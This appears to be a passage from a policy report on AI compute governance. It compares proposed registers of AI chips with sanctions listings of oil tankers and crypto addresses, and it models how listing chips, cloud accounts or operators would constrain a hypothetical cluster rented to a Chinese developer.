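Some people object to a register on privacy grounds, because it would show governments who owns how much computing power, and location checks would add where it is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting tracking to particular chips or large volumes, where individuals have less privacy at stake. That would exempt people who buy a single graphics card, but it would not reassure a foreign company that does not want American officials to see its investments. Convergence Analysis expects substantial pushback from allies if the United States demands reports on sales between two foreign companies. Such a demand would also require a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rules.

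Anything that lets outsiders query a chip might also let them attack it. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia says that its chips contain no tracking hardware and no "kill switches and backdoors", and that its monitoring software can only read data. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia therefore could not switch off a chip even if it learned that the chip was in China. The security objection has more force against Foster's operating licences than against a register, which needs only to identify chips. The register's database would still be a target, because it would show where the world's most valuable computers are.

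Chipmakers also fear losing sales to competitors whose chips nobody tracks. Convergence Analysis expects little harm to Western competitiveness, because registration alone doesn't forbid any sale. Delays are a more immediate concern. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers in Malaysia who had already passed checks now faced another layer of compliance. He said his company would readily adopt Nvidia's software if it helped those customers get approval. For buyers who need an export licence anyway, tracking could make a sale easier. ZDNet Korea reports that the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department waive some requirements that harmed American competitiveness.

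A register started now would miss the chips already sold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers could combine older, unregistered chips with tracked ones and pass a computing threshold without the regulator's knowledge. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' sales records. Honest owners could confirm what they have, and the regulator could investigate the chips still unaccounted for. The regulator could also look for large unregistered clusters by their power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests registering any data centre that uses more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Neither measure would find much in a country that refused to cooperate, and the smuggled chips already in China would mostly stay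 there. Unregistered chips will become less useful to developers as faster ones replace them, so this gap should narrow over several years.

Honest second-hand buyers could end up with barred chips. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* compares chip registers with those for cars and firearms, which also record ownership and transfers. If the barred list were public, a chip buyer could look up the serial number before paying, as a car buyer can. That check would not help if the regulator barred the chip after the sale because of something an earlier owner did. The law could protect a buyer who checked the list and reported the purchase on time, but smugglers might then sell chips to accomplices who claimed to have done the same. Requiring the buyer to present the chip for inspection would make that fraud harder.

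A copied serial number could also harm someone who never dealt with a smuggler. If officials found a barred dealer's server with a number copied from another company's machine, and listed the number on the sticker, they would bar the honest company's server. Officials should therefore read the number fused into the chip or test its key before listing a chip, and promptly lift the bar when an owner can produce the genuine chip.

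## Tankers and crypto wallets: longer records of listing objects and accounts

No government has a record of barring individual chips, but several have listed oil tankers and crypto addresses for years. A tanker, like a chip, has a number that stays with it through every sale. A crypto address is more like a cloud account, because its holder can quickly create another.

### The number on the hull

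The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, introduced ship numbers in 1987, partly to prevent fraud. Cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more have had to carry one since 1996. According to the IMO, a ship keeps its number for life, even if its name, owner or flag changes. The number must be permanently marked on the outside of the ship and inside it. The data company S&P Global Market Intelligence issues all the numbers for free.

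The number has seven digits, and the last one is a check on the others. To test a number, multiply its first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and add up the results. The sum must end in the seventh digit. For the tanker IMO 9281152, the sum is

7×9 + 6×2 + 5×8 + 4×1 + 3×1 + 2×5 = 132,

which ends in 2, as the ship's number does. The test catches most typing errors and nine out of ten invented numbers, but it cannot catch a real number that belongs to another ship.

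The same tanker shows why sanctions authorities rely on the number. Britain, the EU, Canada and Switzerland all listed it between September and December 2025, according to the sanctions database OpenSanctions. In January 2026 it defied an American naval blockade and left Venezuela under the name Cape Balder. A port that searched the lists for its number would still have found it.

The IMO also gives permanent numbers to shipping companies and registered owners, but these are less useful to a sanctions authority because an owner can move a ship to a new company with a new number. Listing the ship itself avoids this problem and works even when nobody knows who the real owner is. By May 2025 the US Treasury had listed 43 of the 56 tankers in a network that C4ADS (2025) calls the Protean Fleet, although no one had publicly identified the people who controlled it. But C4ADS warns that such networks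 can replace their ships.

The Treasury's legal basis for listing a ship is still the ship's link to a company. In January 2025 it listed 183 ships in a single action against Russia's oil trade. Lloyd's List explains that officials looked for tankers that had called at Russian ports where oil sold for more than the G7 price cap of $60 a barrel. They also looked for other tankers under the same management. They treated the manager, operator or owner as part of Russia's energy sector and listed the ships on that basis.

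### Effects on cargoes

Most of these ships belong to Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers with no known Western owner, manager, flag or insurer. In *The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations*, Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska (2026) compared 144 shadow-fleet tankers that the United States had listed but the EU had not with 195 that only the EU had listed. They measured the oil each group carried in the 180 days before and the 180 days after listing, excluding the period companies had to wind down existing contracts. For ships listed long enough ago, they also measured a further 180 days. The table gives their results in millions of barrels a day.

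| Cargo and period | US-listed tankers | EU-listed tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, before listing | 1.71 | 2.06 |
| Crude oil, first 180 days after | 0.44 (−74%) | 1.53 (−26%) |
| Crude oil, next 180 days | 1.02 (−40%) | 1.02 (−50%) |
| Oil products, before listing | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Oil products, first 180 days after | 0.11 (−77%) | 0.26 (−55%) |
| Oil products, next 180 days | 0.04 (−91%) | 0.21 (−64%) |

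The US listings had a much larger immediate effect than the EU ones. US-listed ships carried 75% less crude and products combined in the first period, and EU-listed ships carried 32% less. In the next period the falls were similar, at 51% and 53% respectively.

The later figures are less reliable. They cover only ships that had been on a list for long enough, so unless the totals were adjusted, some of the apparent fall comes from missing ships rather than lost cargoes. The ships were also grouped without regard to British listings, so some tankers in either group may have been under British sanctions as well.

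The US-listed ships also became much less efficient. Their average crude voyage lengthened from 20 days to 38, and the share of voyages with a transfer of oil to or from another ship at sea rose from 3% to 73%. For the EU-listed ships, the average voyage lengthened from 25 days to 30, and the share with a transfer rose from 5% to 8%. A ship-to-ship transfer lets a listed tanker pass its cargo to an unlisted one, which can then enter a port that would have turned the listed ship away.

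Other research is consistent with this. Brooks and Harris (2025), in *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia*, found American listings substantially more effective than EU or British ones. Golovchenko's working paper, summarised in SITE's *Understanding the effect of targeted sanctions against the Russian "shadow fleet"*, found that listed tankers travelled shorter distances and visited fewer ports. The difference between the lists is clearest in India's crude imports, of which US-listed tankers carried 0.5% and tankers listed by the EU and Britain carried 18%, according to the shipping data company Kpler (2025). Kpler counts the EU and British listings together, so its figures don't show which of the two has more effect.

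### Ports, insurers and buyers

American listings had more effect mainly because they create more risk for companies that deal with the ship. The identifier cannot explain the difference, since all three authorities identify a tanker by the same IMO number. An EU listing bars the ship from EU ports and restricts the services it can receive, according to the think tank CEPA, but a shadow tanker sailing from Russia to India may need neither. An American listing also carries the threat of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign companies that deal with a listed party even when no American is involved. An Indian refinery or port that accepted a US-listed tanker could lose access to dollar payments, which would cost it far more than one cargo is worth.

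The threat can stop deliveries within days. The Treasury listed the 183 ships on January 10, 2025. Four days later, at least 20 loaded tankers on the American list had stopped on their way from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, carrying 16 million barrels of crude, according to S&P Global's *Blacklisted oil tankers halt deliveries en route after sanctions clampdown* (2025). The ships could still sail, but their operators could no longer count on a port to let them unload or a buyer to pay.

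Insurance is another way to put pressure on a ship, because ports commonly require proof that its owner can pay for an oil spill. In October 2023, the United States listed its first two tankers for breaching the price cap, including the Turkish-owned Yasa Golden Bosphorus. After the Treasury removed the ship from the list the following April, it could get standard insurance again and soon loaded a cargo of American crude, the shipping news site gCaptain reported. An owner can recover from a listing, though this one lost about half a year of normal business.

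Companies' fear of dealing with listed tankers also fades. None of the tankers listed from October 2023 onwards carried any oil for six months, according to gCaptain. A few then delivered cargoes without trouble and others followed, until at least seven loaded in the first ten days of October 2024. European listings had a similar early effect. None of the 18 tankers in one round by the EU and Britain had loaded again when TradeWinds checked the following month. In 2026, the Washington think tank Brookings reported that volumes on US-listed tankers had fallen drastically but were rising by July, which it took as a sign that companies were less afraid of secondary sanctions. It cautioned that the change was too recent to know whether it would last.

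Some governments have since gone further and detained or seized ships. Kharon reports that early in 2026 the United States detained the Russian-flagged Marinera in the North Atlantic, the French navy detained the Grinch in the Mediterranean, and India seized three tankers that the United States had listed for carrying Iranian oil. The Indian seizures matter most for enforcement because India had been one of the main buyers of Russian oil carried on listed ships.

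### False flags and scrapped ships

A ship's flag shows which country has registered it. Among the US-listed tankers in Katinas and colleagues' study, Panamanian-flagged ships carried 59% of the crude before listing. After listing, the group stopped using the flags of Panama and other large registries. In the first 180 days, ships falsely claiming registration in the Comoros or a similar registry carried about a fifth of the group's remaining crude. In the next 180 days, Russian-flagged ships carried 85%. Owners of EU-listed tankers instead spread them across many small registries, and ships with false flags carried about 15% of that group's crude.

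Evaders can also falsify the IMO number. Ships transmit their name and IMO number by radio through the Automatic Identification System, and a crew can enter another ship's details. C4ADS describes tankers that swapped identities and transmitted false positions while they exchanged oil east of the Strait of Malacca.

A scrapped ship's number suits this purpose particularly well because it is genuine and so passes the check-digit test, and the real ship will never appear in another port at the same time. Analysts call a tanker that uses one a "zombie" vessel. A port or buyer can expose the fraud by checking whether the original ship went to a breaker's yard, or by comparing satellite images of the tanker with the original's length and deck layout. An inspector on board can also look for the markings inside the ship, which are harder to change than a radio signal.

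Because the number lasts as long as the hull, a listing can also make a ship hard to scrap. According to S&P Global, shipbreakers in South Asia refuse listed tankers, which is partly why the world's tankers are getting older. It counted 940 tankers, with an average age of 20 years, that had broken sanctions or were at high risk of doing so. The scrap dealer GMS has suggested changing the sanctions rules so that owners can dispose of such ships. Unless the rules change, some will probably keep carrying oil, with a growing risk of accidents.

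### What the tanker record suggests for chips

The main difference between tankers and chips is how often their use depends on outside parties. A tanker enters a port every few weeks, and each time a port authority, an insurer and a buyer must decide whether to deal with it. US-sanctioned tankers had to make detours of thousands of kilometres and use an unlisted partner to get their oil ashore. A chip can sit in one building for years, and a developer can download a trained model without anyone checking which chip trained it.

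Only the operator, the colocation host and the electricity supplier deal with an installed chip continuously. A list of barred chips would depend on them to refuse service, as ports do to listed tankers. The Indian figures suggest that foreign companies will refuse if the penalty is large enough. The Entity List's penalties do not cut off a foreign colocation host from dollar payments, so a chip list backed only by them might work more like the EU's tanker list than the American one.

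The number of chips is another problem. Authorities and private analysts can follow 940 tankers one by one because each is hundreds of metres long and visible from space. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported $4.6 billion of hardware, which would come to roughly 130,000 chips at the price of about $35,000 per chip in the Earthmade smuggling case. That single group would then hold about 140 times as many objects as there are tankers on the list, all of them indoors.

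The trade in scrapped ships' numbers suggests a weakness in the proposed chip registers. Data centres will retire many chips as faster ones replace them. If a register still lists a retired chip as active, a smuggler can put its number on a dummy or a barred chip. Registers should therefore record each chip's destruction and require the owner to prove it. Reading the number fused into the silicon would stop most of this fraud, much as inspecting the inside of the hull does for ships.

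### How the Treasury lists wallets

A crypto address is a string of characters to which people can send cryptocurrency. Its holder controls the money with a secret key. Software can create a new address and key in less than a second, for free and without anyone's permission. Moving money to the new address is harder to hide, because the blockchain, the cryptocurrency's shared public ledger, permanently records the transfer.

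The US Treasury first put crypto addresses on its sanctions list in November 2018, in the entries for two Iranians accused of exchanging ransom payments for local currency. A listed address helps identify the sanctioned person, as a passport number does. The sanctions apply to the person and all their property, including addresses the Treasury has not found. Crypto exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, check payments against the listed addresses and block any that match. The Treasury also lists exchanges themselves, including two used by Iran (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran's IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*).

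Crypto addresses mostly stop moving funds after they are listed. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) counted transactions at listed addresses before and after the Treasury acted. Those listed under the Russia programme had moved almost $40 million in 553 transactions before listing, and $162 in four transactions afterwards. But the figures would look the same if every owner had simply opened a new address. Seven of the listed parties were still moving funds from their listed addresses in the week after listing.

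### The Tornado Cash listing

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. It said criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs that are stored on the Ethereum blockchain and run automatically. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. If a thousand people have each paid 1 ether into the pool, an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal.

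The listing differed from earlier ones because it named the addresses of the software itself. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change the contracts, so nobody could switch them off.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, covers activity from January 2020 to December 2023. The table shows weekly averages, and the figures for new addresses are calculated from the paper's estimates.

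| Weekly average | Before listing | After listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

These comparisons before and after the listing lack a similar unlisted service as a control. Cryptocurrency prices also slumped in 2022, which could account for part of the fall. But activity dropped abruptly when the Treasury announced the listing, and the market value of the service's own token fell by about 60% within days, so the listing probably caused most of the fall.

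Tornado Cash's code kept working throughout, but its main websites went offline, which left users without an easy way to reach the contracts, and some exchanges blocked payments linked to the listed addresses. Many remaining users left their money in the pools for longer, so every pool except the largest, for deposits of 100 ether, held more on average after the listing than before it. A pool hides its users better when it holds more money, so Tornado Cash remained useful to anyone who could still reach it.

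Brownworth and colleagues also studied the "block builders" who choose which transactions go into each new section, or block, of the Ethereum ledger. Many ignored the listing at first. In August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the Treasury's authority, and builders responsible for 89% of blocks then stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Nearly all the transactions that still went through then depended on one company, Titan Builder, which produced 10.6% of blocks.

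Although almost all the other builders refused, one willing builder, Titan, was enough to keep the delay short. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If each block has a 10.6% chance of being Titan's, a user waits an average of 9.4 blocks, or just under two minutes. The service would have been in serious trouble if Titan had stopped too.

### The appeals ruling and the delisting

Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury a month after the listing. They lost in Texas but won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign party has an interest. The appeals court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own the unchangeable contracts because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. It therefore held that the Treasury had no power to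 block them.

The ruling did not protect contracts that a developer can still change, or the wallets of a listed person. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, after more than 31 months. The listing had also affected lawful users, such as people who wanted to keep their spending private from anyone who knew their wallet address.

### From Garantex to Grinex

Garantex was a Russian crypto exchange, founded in Estonia and run from Moscow. The United States listed it in April 2022, but it kept operating under its own name for almost three more years. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* says Garantex processed more than $100 billion while under sanctions. The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack* gives a lower figure of $96 billion for Garantex's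 total transactions. According to American prosecutors, Garantex moved its working wallets to new addresses every day so that US exchanges would not recognise them.

The exchange closed only after a police operation. On March 6, 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency (summarised by the law firm Willkie, 2025), but by then a replacement already existed.

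| Event | Date | Time from the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury lists Garantex | April 2022 | 35 months before |
| Grinex set up in Kyrgyzstan | December 2024 | About 3 months before |
| Authorities seize Garantex's website | March 6, 2025 | |
| Treasury lists Grinex | August 14, 2025 | 161 days after |
| Grinex goes offline | April 15, 2026 | About 13 months after |

The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), concluded that Garantex's leaders had prepared a contingency plan months ahead. Early in 2025 they began moving funds into A7A5, a digital token backed by roubles in a Russian bank. After the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex directed its customers to Grinex, which credited them with A7A5 equal to their frozen balances. This gave customers a strong reason to move to the renamed exchange.

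The Treasury took 161 days to list Grinex. On the same day, it listed Garantex again, along with three executives and six associated companies, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*. FinanceFeeds' *US Sanctions Russian Crypto Exchange Garantex Again, Targets Its Successor Grinex* notes that the listing also included Bitcoin, Ether and Tron addresses. Grinex was openly recruiting Garantex's customers, and analysts could see on the public ledger that its addresses overlapped with Garantex's listed wallets. But officials still had to assemble a case and decide whom else to include, which may explain some of the delay.

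Grinex stayed open for eight months after its listing and closed only when hackers stole more than 1 billion roubles ($13.7 million). It blamed the theft on Western intelligence services but published no proof.

Governments also targeted the payment network behind the token. The EU sanctioned A7A5's head, a Russian bank chairman and two companies in July 2026, according to The Insider's *EU sanctions A7 cryptocurrency network and Russian banking executive*. In October the Treasury designated the whole A7 network as a transnational criminal organisation and proposed banning some transfers that involve its agents, as The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports. Trading in A7A5 had already fallen by 96% by late July, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, which attributes the fall to Western sanctions. The loss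 of Grinex, where former Garantex customers held and used the token, probably also contributed.

### What the wallet record suggests for cloud accounts

The Tornado Cash ruling should be little obstacle to barring a chip or a cloud account. Someone owns every chip, and a cloud provider can close any account. A ban on an account can therefore stop the service, whereas the Treasury could only discourage people from using Tornado Cash.

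Garantex is a better guide to what a barred reseller of computing power might do. The reseller's owners could register a second company, sign a contract with another operator and tell their tenants where to go before anyone closed the first account. If officials took 161 days to list the second company, a tenant could complete two two-month training runs in that time. Officials would do better to look for a successor before they act and to list both companies on the same day.

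Finding the successor would be harder than it was with Grinex, because cloud providers have no shared public ledger. The old provider might see a tenant copy its data elsewhere but not learn who now runs its work.

Moving a reseller's tenants would also be harder than moving Garantex's customers. Grinex only had to credit those customers' balances in a token that its partners could issue, whereas a replacement reseller needs physical chips. Like Tornado Cash's users, the tenants need only one willing supplier, but finding one for a large cluster could take months instead of two minutes.

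## One cluster under three kinds of listing

The tanker and wallet records come from different targets, so they cannot show which unit would work best against a single target. This section therefore compares the units using a hypothetical cluster. A Malaysian operator owns 2,000 H100s in a colocation host's building in Johor. It rents them all to a reseller, which rents them to an AI developer headquartered in China. The operator has another 500 H100s in the same building, which it rents to Malaysian companies.

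The developer's 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 31,680,000, so the arrangement needs a licence under section 744.24 despite the reseller in between. Suppose nobody applied for one and US officials have found out. They could list the chips, the developer's account with the reseller, or the operator.

Only the operator's listing exists in current law, as an entry on the Entity List. For the chips, we assume a law that forbids anyone to buy, house or repair them. For the account, we assume an order that closes it and forbids providers to open another for the same customer. We also assume that Malaysia enforces both bans, since American penalties alone might not make a local host or reseller comply.

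### Selling, renaming and using a middleman

If officials list the chips by serial number, the owner cannot avoid the ban by selling them or putting a shell company's name on the lease, because the ban applies regardless of who holds them. A buyer would own barred chips, and the host would still have to disconnect them. But the host sees only closed cabinets, so officials would have to give it the serial numbers and the right to open the servers, or send an inspector.

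Changing the serial numbers works better for the evader. New stickers would probably deceive a host, and would deceive an inspector who read only labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then testing the chip's cryptographic key. The developer can keep using the chips until someone runs that test. Even a perfectly enforced ban would remove only these 2,000 chips, and the developer could rent 2,000 others.

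Listing the account works fastest, because the reseller can close it the same day. A later sale of the chips would not reopen it. But the reseller would then have 2,000 idle chips and lose about $2.3 million a month, at the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid, so it would have a strong reason not to ask why a new customer wanted the same number of H100s. The developer could be back on the same machines under another name within a day.

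A front company could deceive even an honest reseller. The reseller could check whether the company's declared use of the chips fits its line of business, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concedes that this would probably fail against someone able to set up or buy a company with a suitable business.

Listing the operator leaves the chips running. The operator could try to sell them to an unlisted company. But according to A&O Shearman, transferring advanced chips within Malaysia has required a licence since November 2026, whether or not either party is listed. Parties who followed the rule would therefore have to tell BIS about the sale. If they ignored it, the host would still see a new name on the lease, though the developer might not notice anything.

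Changing the operator's name does not lift the listing. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. CSIS reports that Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, to names with no obvious connection to the old one, and that BIS amended the entry each time. A newly founded company would not be on the list, so it could order parts for the cluster, as could an independent purchasing agent. Delivering the parts to the listed operator without a licence would be illegal, but the supplier would have to notice where they were going. BIS can make that easier by listing the address too. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added three addresses along with 26 entities.

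The operator may not need many replacement chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the cluster would lose nine chips a year and still have almost 99% of its chips after three years. Switches and power supplies also fail, but the operator can buy some of these from suppliers outside US jurisdiction. The developer would lose its computing power much sooner if the host ended the lease, as DayOne reportedly decided to do with Speedmatrix.

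| Listed | Evasion | Who could notice | Who must act | Does the developer lose computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Operator sells them | A buyer who looks up the numbers | Buyer and host | Yes, until it rents other chips |
| Chips | Operator changes the serial numbers | An inspector who reads the fused number or tests the key | Inspector, then host | Not before an inspection |
| Chips | Shell company takes over the lease | Host, if it can check the numbers | Host | Yes, until it rents other chips |
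| Account | Operator sells the chips | Reseller | Reseller | Yes |
| Account | Developer returns under a new name | Reseller, from payments and the size of the order | Reseller | For about a day |
| Account | Front company rents the chips | Front company; others only by tracing its money or clients | Front company, and the reseller if it finds out | Until the front company signs a contract |
| Operator | It sells the chips | BIS, if anyone applies for a licence; host | Seller and buyer | No, if the buyer keeps the reseller as a customer |
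| Operator | Its owners start a new company | Suppliers and host | BIS, by listing the new company; suppliers, if they know the parts are for the listed one | No, unless the host ends the lease |
| Operator | Purchasing agent orders parts | Supplier, from the delivery address | Supplier | No, unless the host ends the lease |

Listing the account is therefore the best way to interrupt the developer's work, if the reseller cooperates. Listing the operator mainly limits how far the cluster can grow.

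### How long a listing constrains the evader

A simple model helps compare the delays. It is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers rather than measurements. Suppose an evader is constrained while it gets a new identity, then works freely until officials list that one too, and then repeats the cycle. The share of time it is constrained is

c × T / (T + L),

where T is the time needed to get the new identity, L is the time until officials list it, and c is the chance that anyone checks the list.

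For a company, let T be 2 months and L be 24 months, close to the delay in listing Megaspeed. If everyone checks, so that c is 1, the company is constrained for 2/26 of the time, or 7.7%. For an account, let T be 1 day and L be 14 days. The share is then 1/15, or 6.7%. Officials find the account about 50 times faster than the company, but its holder replaces it about 60 times faster, so the two shares are nearly the same.

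| Listing | T | L | Share if c = 1 | Share if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 months | 24 months | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Company, with faster listing | 2 months | 2 months | 50% | 25% |
| Account, customer returns to the same chips | 1 day | 14 days | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Account, customer has to find another cluster | 60 days | 14 days | 81% | 41% |
| Chip, inspectors read only the sticker | 1 day | 365 days | 0.3% | 0.1% |
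| Chip, inspectors read the fused number or test the key | 60 months | 12 months | 83% | 42% |

Governments have the most control over L when they list companies. According to BIS, the committee that decides on Entity List entries must vote within 30 days after its chair circulates a proposal, unless all members agree to a delay. Most of a two-year wait therefore comes from the investigation before the proposal or from a decision not to make one. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, says the United States had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The committee has worked faster in the past. CSIS calculates that BIS added names every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024.

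For a large cloud account, T matters more. The one-day figure assumes that the reseller lets the developer back onto the same chips. A two-month training job would then take about 64 days instead of 60 if the developer saved its progress and lost one day after each ban. If the reseller refused and finding another cluster took two months, the developer would spend most of its time searching.

Once inspectors use an identifier that the holder can't easily change, the most important input for a chip is c, the chance of a check. The last row uses 60 months to represent a chip that keeps its number for its whole working life. If c is 5%, the chip is constrained for about 4% of the time. Halving L from 12 months to 6 raises that share to only 4.5%, but increasing c to 50% raises it to 42%. A regulator with a list of barred chips should therefore fund inspections before spending more on finding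 chips to list.

However, the last row describes the chip, and the developer can rent a different one. If the developer found another 2,000 chips within two months and officials took two years to list them, it would be constrained 7.7% of the time, the same as the company.

The model also doesn't account for evaders who prepare their next identity in advance. Garantex's successor, for example, existed three months before police seized the exchange. Such preparation makes T almost zero, so faster listing achieves very little. "Constrained" also means different things in different rows. A listed company cannot buy American chips but can run those it has, whereas the customer of a closed account cannot compute at all.

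### Wrong listings and how to undo them

A mistaken listing of the operator would harm the most people. If the host ended the lease, the Malaysian companies renting the other 500 chips would lose their service too. According to BIS, its removal procedure is open to listed entities, to owners and operators of listed addresses and, under the suspended Affiliates Rule, to companies owned by listed parties. The Malaysian companies could not use it, and the host could apply only if BIS had listed its address.

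The operator itself could apply for removal, but the voting rules favour keeping it on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the committee adds an entry by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. With five agencies taking part, three votes could list the operator and one vote against removal could keep it there, although an agency that lost could take the matter to a higher committee. BIS says the written decision on a removal request is final.

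Companies on the Entity List have less recourse to the courts than companies on some other American lists, and those that have sued have struggled. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections under which judges review whether an agency acted reasonably. *Contrary to National Security*, a law journal article on the growth of the Entity List, contrasts this with the case of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which challenged its place on a Pentagon list. The court in that case used the Act's standard to test the Pentagon's explanation.

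In June 2026 the Pentagon added the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts defence contracts rather than exports. The company called its inclusion "clearly a mistake", according to Telegraph India's *US adds BYD, Alibaba, Baidu and other tech giants*. About five months later the Pentagon removed it under a court order. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), a blog article, reports that the judge found officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. For example, a fund that puts 5% of its $1 billion into a company worth $50 billion owns only 0.1% of that company. A company put on the Entity List because of the same error would have to persuade the agencies that had made it.

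BIS can correct a problem quickly when it wants to. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that Arrow Electronics, an American distributor affected by an Entity List action, got BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after the action. Arrow is one of the few large distributors of AI chips, so it probably received more attention than a small Malaysian operator would.

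Wrongly closing an account harms fewer people but takes effect at once. The customer would have to appeal to the reseller first, and the reseller could restore access within minutes if it had kept the data and the chips were still free. If the reseller had already rented the 2,000 chips to someone else, the customer might wait months for a similar cluster. The government should require the reseller to keep the data and hold the chips for a few days while it hears an appeal.

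When officials bar a chip, whoever owns it at the time bears the loss. At the price in the Earthmade smuggling case, a company that had bought one second-hand server with eight chips might lose about $280,000. Officials could correct a wrongly listed number after an inspection, but an honest buyer of a smuggled chip would need compensation or a legal exemption.

### Combining the units

Researchers on compute governance mostly recommend combining several kinds of control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes continuous location checks based on network delay, periodic video inspections, and visits for risky exports or when something looks wrong. It also proposes checks on buyers and on how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. The paper accepts that an evader can defeat any one method but argues that the costs of defeating them add up. *Toward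 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines a chip register with licences, supply contracts and pressure on cloud platforms.

Nuclear inspections show the risk of relying on one method. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on visiting particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to judge each country on a wider range of information. A chip inspector who visited only registered data centres could similarly miss an unregistered one.

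Sanctions researchers focus instead on whether lists are kept up to date and whether third parties face pressure to comply. A government that combined three lists might gain little if it stopped updating them, which is the weakness CSIS saw in the Entity List. It might also gain little if hosts risked no more by ignoring the lists than foreign ports did by ignoring the EU's tanker list.

BIS already combines conditions in its January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China. According to the Federal Register, the rule requires customer checks and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The cap limits the damage if a buyer's checks fail.

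Extra checks add much less if they depend on the same evidence. Suppose three checks each have a 50% chance of exposing the developer. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same false company registration, the chance may stay at 50%. A good design should therefore combine evidence from the machines, the customer's money and the building.

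### A layered design for the cluster

One such design for the cluster would have four parts:

- The operator registers all 2,500 chips, and inspectors make unannounced visits to read the fused numbers or test the keys.
- The reseller must identify any customer that wants more than 12,000,000 TPP, and a new customer of that size waits 30 days while the reseller and officials check it.
- Auditors examine the operator's records of how it allocates chips.
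- BIS lists the operator or the reseller only if it hides information or keeps serving a barred customer, and the host then gives the other tenants 90 days to move.

Inspections and location checks would find nothing wrong at first, because all the chips are in Johor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also suggests asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, and argues that this would add little to the normal work of replacing failed chips. That is true only for a few requests. A sample of 60 chips would probably reveal a 5% shortfall, but the cluster needs only nine replacements a year, so sending that many would mean handling nearly seven times as many chips. Visits would be more practical for a sample of that size.

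The allocation records would be more revealing. The paper describes an audit that estimates each customer's total computation as

peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the developer used 2,000 of them for 60 days at 40% of that speed, the total would be

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds × 2,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

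The operator would have this total under the reseller's name. But if the operator's records showed that a single job had occupied all 2,000 chips, the reseller could not plausibly claim to be serving hundreds of small businesses. The auditors could ask the reseller to name that one large customer. They would see commercially sensitive records, but not the developer's code or data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes usage reports twice a year, which would be too slow here, since a two-month job could start and finish between reports. Monthly reports would give officials a chance to stop it.

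The design would make selling the chips less useful. The register would show the buyer as the new owner, who would have to identify the large customer again. If the parties hid the sale, an inspector would still expect the old owner to produce the chips. Section 744.24 would already bind the new owner.

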